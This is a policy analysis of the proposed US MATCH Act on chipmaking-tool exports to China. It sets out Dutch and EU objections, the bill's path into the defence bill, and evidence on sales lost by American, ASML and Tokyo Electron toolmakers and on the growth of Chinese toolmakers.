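The Dutch government's first objection is that each country sets its own export rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson made this point in November 2026 and called extraterritorial measures, meaning laws that govern conduct in another country, "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, likewise said that allies must negotiate export controls and not impose them on one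 another, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

The Netherlands and Japan have their own licensing laws and had already used them to restrict the most specialised tools. Some of the MATCH Act's requirements go beyond those laws, so a government could need new legislation to comply, and 150 days is little time to pass it. The bill accepts other controls "having the same practical effect", so an ally has some choice of method but must achieve the same result.

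The second objection is economic. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and Sjoerdsma said the bill could leave it unable to do business there. That claim looks too strong for the House text as introduced, which spares existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate. Still, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion, and JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimated that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

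ASML also argues that the policy would be counterproductive. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting its sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. Members of the Dutch parliament similarly warned US lawmakers in a letter in early December that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wanted to protect, The Hague Insider reports in *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

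SIA made almost the same argument in 2024 about the American ban on servicing, and common controls alone do not address it. To address it, the bill would also cut off Chinese toolmakers by requiring licences, with a policy of denial, for everything sold to them from the United States or by an allied producer. That would slow them if they still need foreign parts, but it would also give them a strong reason to stop relying on those parts.

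The servicing provision is the most contested. The House text defines servicing to include remote help, software updates, calibration and training, so a machine already installed in a restricted factory would gradually lose the support that keeps it accurate. Supporters of the bill want this because it would affect tools that China bought before any control applied. ASML would lose the continuing business of servicing machines that these factories have already paid for.

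### Into the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced an amended version of the MATCH Act in April. In July senators prepared to add the act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

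House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three by 3 December, when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that ASML and others would need US permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban. The change eased one of ASML's main concerns, but how much it helps these companies depends on how often BIS grants permission. Faisal does not say who asked for the change.

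Congress had not held its final votes by 5 December, and the Dutch government was preparing for the bill to pass. If it did, the government planned to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce the law, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, had said in late November that he would raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. But a senior European official cited by 葉 said that when the EU complained, the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative. Jetten then announced that he would appeal directly to Congress, The Hague Insider reported on 5 December in *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

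## What the evidence shows about lost sales and rivals' gains

Supporters and opponents of the MATCH Act disagree partly about how much Chinese and other foreign rivals have already gained from the American controls. For years the evidence came mostly from the companies' own claims, because toolmakers seldom publish sales by customer. Congress released better figures in October 2025.

### Sales to restricted entities

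The House Select Committee on the CCP asked all five toolmakers about their sales to "restricted entities", meaning Chinese companies on at least one of three US government lists and their known affiliates. Between fiscal 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' sales to entities already restricted at the time of sale fell 56%, to $786 million. The two foreign companies' combined sales to such entities more than tripled in the two years to 2024, when Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML sold them $2.98 billion.

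These figures are good evidence that the rules restrict American companies more than foreign ones, but weaker evidence of how much business moved to rivals. A 56% fall to $786 million implies that American sales started at about $1.8 billion and dropped by about $1 billion, or 2% of the companies' worldwide revenue. The foreign companies gained at least $2.8 billion, so most of their gain can't have come from the drop in American sales. However, American sales might also have grown if the rules had allowed it.

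ASML accounts for most of the foreign total and has no American competitor in lithography. Its Chinese customers mainly switched from one ASML model to another. After the Dutch government restricted the best immersion models in 2023, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero, while orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. China took 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26% in 2022. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is more relevant to the American complaint, though some of it was presumably for coating and developing machines, which Applied Materials does not make.

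Sales to restricted entities can also rise without any gain in market share, because the lists keep growing. The US government listed the memory maker YMTC in December 2022. If Tokyo Electron had been selling YMTC $300 million of tools every year, its sales to restricted entities would have risen by $300 million after the listing, even though it had won no new business. Some of the tripling must come from such additions to the lists. Two of the three lists also do not restrict exports.

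American companies found other customers. Lam's sales to entities already restricted fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, the share of its Chinese revenue from companies that the US had not yet restricted, but would by February 2025, rose from about 10% to 52%. The House committee suspects that some of these newer companies were taking the place of the restricted ones, though it did not accuse Lam of breaking any law. Tokyo Electron's sales shifted in the same direction, but less, even though no Japanese rule required it, so part of Lam's shift probably reflects where new factories were opening.

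The committee's most useful comparison measures 2024 sales as a share of each pair's worldwide revenue. It excludes Applied Materials, whose data were not comparable.

| | To entities already restricted at the time of sale | To all entities restricted by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and KLA | 2% | 20% |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 9% | 19% |

The two pairs depended about equally on sales to companies that ended up on the lists. The American pair made only a tenth of those sales after the customer was listed, while the foreign pair made nearly half. So a listing cuts off American sales, but much of the Chinese demand had already moved to companies that were still unlisted.

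The $786 million total is flawed because Applied Materials counted sales to companies that were on the lists in November 2024, whether or not they were listed at the time of the sale, and left out affiliates. Its 2022 figure may therefore include sales to YMTC from before it was listed, which would make the American decline look steeper than it was. The committee says in a footnote that American sales to entities restricted at the time of sale grew by 16%, which contradicts its main text. The rest of the report suggests that the footnote swaps two definitions.

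In the first months of 2025, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold less to restricted entities than in 2024, but more than in 2022. The committee could not tell whether the companies were reducing these sales permanently or only delaying them.

### Lam at YMTC and KLA in inspection

In their August 2024 letter to BIS, Zoe Lofgren and Alex Padilla cited Lam's business with YMTC and KLA's inspection tool business. Public data can't confirm either example, but the examples give some idea of who might have gained.

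YMTC was among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. That ranking covers the whole period, so it could reflect American sales made before the December 2022 listing. An investor in YMTC told the *Financial Times* in April 2024 that the company uses Chinese equipment if it can, then looks to countries other than the United States, and otherwise develops the tool with a supplier. In etching, Lam's main line, a Chinese company seems to have gained a lot, and common controls with Japan would not have prevented this. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2023 that AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, expected its share of one type of etching equipment to reach 60%, up from 24% in October 2022, as Lam's Chinese sales dropped.

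*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, 2024), a CSIS report, cites both press reports and makes the fullest case that China is replacing American tools. Reinsch and colleagues disclose that Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, an American maker of inspection tools, funded the report. Much of its evidence on foreign rivals comes from interviews with unnamed people in the industry. Several American toolmakers said they had quickly lost market share to suppliers from third countries, and one person described a Japanese toolmaker removing American parts and advertising the fact. These accounts fit what SEMI's president wrote in 2021, but they come from companies with an interest in the answer. Reinsch and colleagues acknowledge that public data on market share are too scarce to measure the effect, and they propose that the Commerce Department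 survey the toolmakers.

The evidence for KLA is weaker. Chinese inspection companies are small, and the *South China Morning Post* listed inspection among the few areas where Chinese factories had made little progress in replacing foreign tools. Any orders KLA lost therefore more likely went to Japanese, German or Israeli companies, but nobody has published figures to confirm it.

Sales to PXW, a less famous customer, are better evidence. PXW is a chipmaker in Huawei's network that the US government listed in December 2022. According to the House committee, it was a top-30 Chinese customer of ASML and Tokyo Electron but not of any of the American companies. Tokyo Electron probably supplied PXW with some tools that Lam or Applied Materials could have sold.

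Japanese exports of chipmaking tools to China rose 82% in the year to the first quarter of 2024. But China's share of the major Western toolmakers' revenue nearly doubled over the same year, so Japan's exports could have grown that much without taking market share from American companies.

### What American companies lost

The most careful study of the cost to American companies is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which covers exporters generally. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two similar lists, then used a database of supply relationships to find the American companies that sold to those organisations.

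In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of about $130 billion across 156 suppliers. The economists also compared affected suppliers with other US exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Over three years, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 7.1%. Their capital spending did not clearly change, and the study did not measure research spending, on which SIA's argument depends.

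Foreign companies that already supplied the listed Chinese organisations saw their revenue rise, and the effect was stronger for companies from countries allied with the United States. The listed organisations also formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers. These results are the best statistical evidence that a control binding mainly American companies shifts business to other suppliers, though they aren't specific to chipmaking tools.

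The American suppliers formed no new relationships with customers at home or in allied countries to make up for those they lost. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* treats this as a threat to the industry's economies of scale, because chip companies have to spread huge fixed costs over many sales. The lack of new relationships matters less for toolmakers, which already supply nearly every large chipmaker. If a factory opens in Taiwan instead of China, Lam can sell more machines to an existing customer. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said in October 2022 that customers who chose not to invest in China would move the investment elsewhere, and that this made little difference to KLA.

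The $130 billion figure is a fall in market value, which reflects investors' expectations, added up across listings from 2010 to 2022. It therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of the October 2022 rules, whose end-use controls did not work through lists of companies anyway.

Three of the same economists later found that the fall in share prices did not last. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli (2025) studied the mutual funds that held these shares and measured an initial drop of 3.6% in a somewhat different sample. In a September 2026 revision, they report that the share prices later recovered, and they offer two possible explanations. Funds may have sold in a hurry and pushed the price too low, in which case the first drop overstated the damage. Or investors may have come to see the companies as riskier and demanded a higher return for holding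 them, in which case the drop reflected a real cost and the later gains compensated investors for the risk. The recovery makes $130 billion a poor estimate of permanent losses, but it does not reverse the fall in revenue.

### Record sales to China

The toolmakers' accounts seem at first to contradict the industry's complaint. Gregory Allen's CSIS report *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, funded by the RAND Corporation, shows that the combined revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from China grew faster than their revenue from the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024. The 2024 figures are partly estimates. The same was broadly true of ASML and the leading Japanese toolmakers. In 2024 the five toolmakers earned $38 billion from China, 66% more than in 2022.

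Allen's main explanation is stockpiling. Chinese factories expected tighter controls and bought early, and toolmakers' executives said in 2024 that customers had not yet installed many of the machines. Some toolmakers gave the House committee another reason, that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, which freed capacity to fill old Chinese orders. Under either explanation, the controls coincided with a temporary boom in sales to China. ASML's figures fit this account, since China provided 36% of its sales in 2024 and the company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026.

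A company's sales can grow while its market share shrinks. If Chinese spending on tools doubles and an American company's Chinese sales rise by 50%, the company loses a quarter of its share. American toolmakers told Reinsch and colleagues that their Chinese sales would have grown much faster if customers had not been avoiding American tools. Allen's figures can't be used to test this claim because they compare American companies' sales in China with their own sales elsewhere, not with their rivals' sales in China.

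Allen did find one clear effect on the United States, which lost some of the manufacturing even though the three companies kept the sales. In 2016 the companies' equipment sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of all American exports of such equipment to China. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so most of the machines were shipping from other countries. People in the industry told Allen that companies had at first moved production to avoid controls that applied only to exports from US soil. KLA has factories in Singapore and Israel, for example, and Lam's largest is in Malaysia.

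More recent results show that American toolmakers can prosper under the controls. Applied Materials' revenue rose 21% to a record $34.45 billion in the fiscal year ending in October 2026 (권, 2026, *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*). Fourth-quarter revenue was 53% higher than a year earlier, and Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) attributes the increase to demand for AI chips. These totals do not separate China from other markets, so they don't show whether Applied lost business there. But a company with record revenue is not short of money for research, so SIA's warning about future American products is less urgent than it seemed in 2020.

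### How large are China's toolmakers?

Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2023 run from under 10% to nearly half.

| Measure | Chinese toolmakers' share |
|---|---|
| Value of equipment bought in China, 2023 (CSIS) | 9.6% |
| Home market share, 2023 (House committee) | 14% |
| Home market share, estimate by Bernstein, an equity research firm | 15% |
| "Localisation rate", 2023 (Reinsch and colleagues) | 40% |
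| Tenders from Chinese foundries, January–August 2023, counted by Huatai Securities | 47% |

The lowest and highest figures can both be right. A share of tenders counts contracts won, so a contract for a simple cleaning machine may count as much as one for a lithography machine. The lower figures weight purchases by price. For the same set of orders, the two measures would agree if the average foreign order were worth about eight times the average Chinese one, or five times using Bernstein's 15%. That is believable, since ASML's machines sold for an average of more than $40 million each in 2024. Huatai also looked only at Chinese foundries, while the 9.6% covers every customer operating in China, including foreign-owned factories, which have less reason to buy Chinese equipment.

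The lower figures are the better guide to the revenue that American companies have lost so far. The tender figure may be more useful for judging where the market is heading, since a factory that gets used to a Chinese cleaning tool may later try a Chinese etching tool. Chinese toolmakers still sell almost entirely for older kinds of chip, but they are growing quickly. The House committee puts their share of their home market at 6% in 2020, less than half the 2023 figure, and revenue at Naura, one of the largest, rose by about 50% in 2023.

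### Did the controls speed them up?

China planned to replace foreign tools well before the current controls. In September 2015 it published a roadmap that called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre production by 2020 and 30% for 20- to 14-nanometre production by 2025. The roadmap also set dates for Chinese immersion and EUV lithography machines. The government invested in AMEC in 2015 and gave Naura $1.3 billion in 2021.

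Allen concludes that China would have pursued self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. At the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers in his data, research spending grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that the 2022 rules may have held these companies back by denying them American parts and expertise. Stockpiling may also explain the slowdown, because factories that were hoarding foreign machines needed fewer Chinese ones for a while. The slowdown may be smaller than it looks, because his data leave out Huawei's toolmaking ventures, which publish no accounts. A subsidiary of SiCarrier, a toolmaker close to Huawei, is reportedly testing a lithography machine with SMIC.

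Reinsch and colleagues interpret the same history differently. They point out that Chinese chipmakers often ignored the official targets and bought the best foreign tools. They argue that the chipmakers themselves began to see American suppliers as a risk after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, and that this view grew much stronger after October 2022.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about the Chinese government's goals and the other about customers' choices. Allen gives the best example of the second. In 2019 YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people working on it full time at the company and its suppliers. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, but the controls on other companies had given it a commercial reason to do what the Chinese government had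 wanted for years. This supports the industry's claim about design-out. But the campaign began more than three years before the October 2022 rules, so those rules can't explain all of the shift, and lifting them now probably wouldn't reverse it.

An older American rule allows a cleaner test. In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of a set of goods with military uses, after dropping 18 product categories from a draft list of 77. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with those that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the restricted products fell by almost 90% from the United States and by 55% from the whole world, so other foreign suppliers did not replace the lost American supply, even though the rule was unilateral. The affected Chinese companies raised their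 research spending by 49%, and patent applications related to the restricted products more than quadrupled among their Chinese suppliers.

The first result goes against the industry's argument about foreign rivals. But BIS had chosen the products partly by checking whether other countries sold them, and it kept the ones that were harder to replace, so the result is weak evidence about an etching tool that Tokyo Electron also makes. The second result supports the industry's warning about Chinese competitors, although a patent doesn't show that a company can build a machine that works in a factory.
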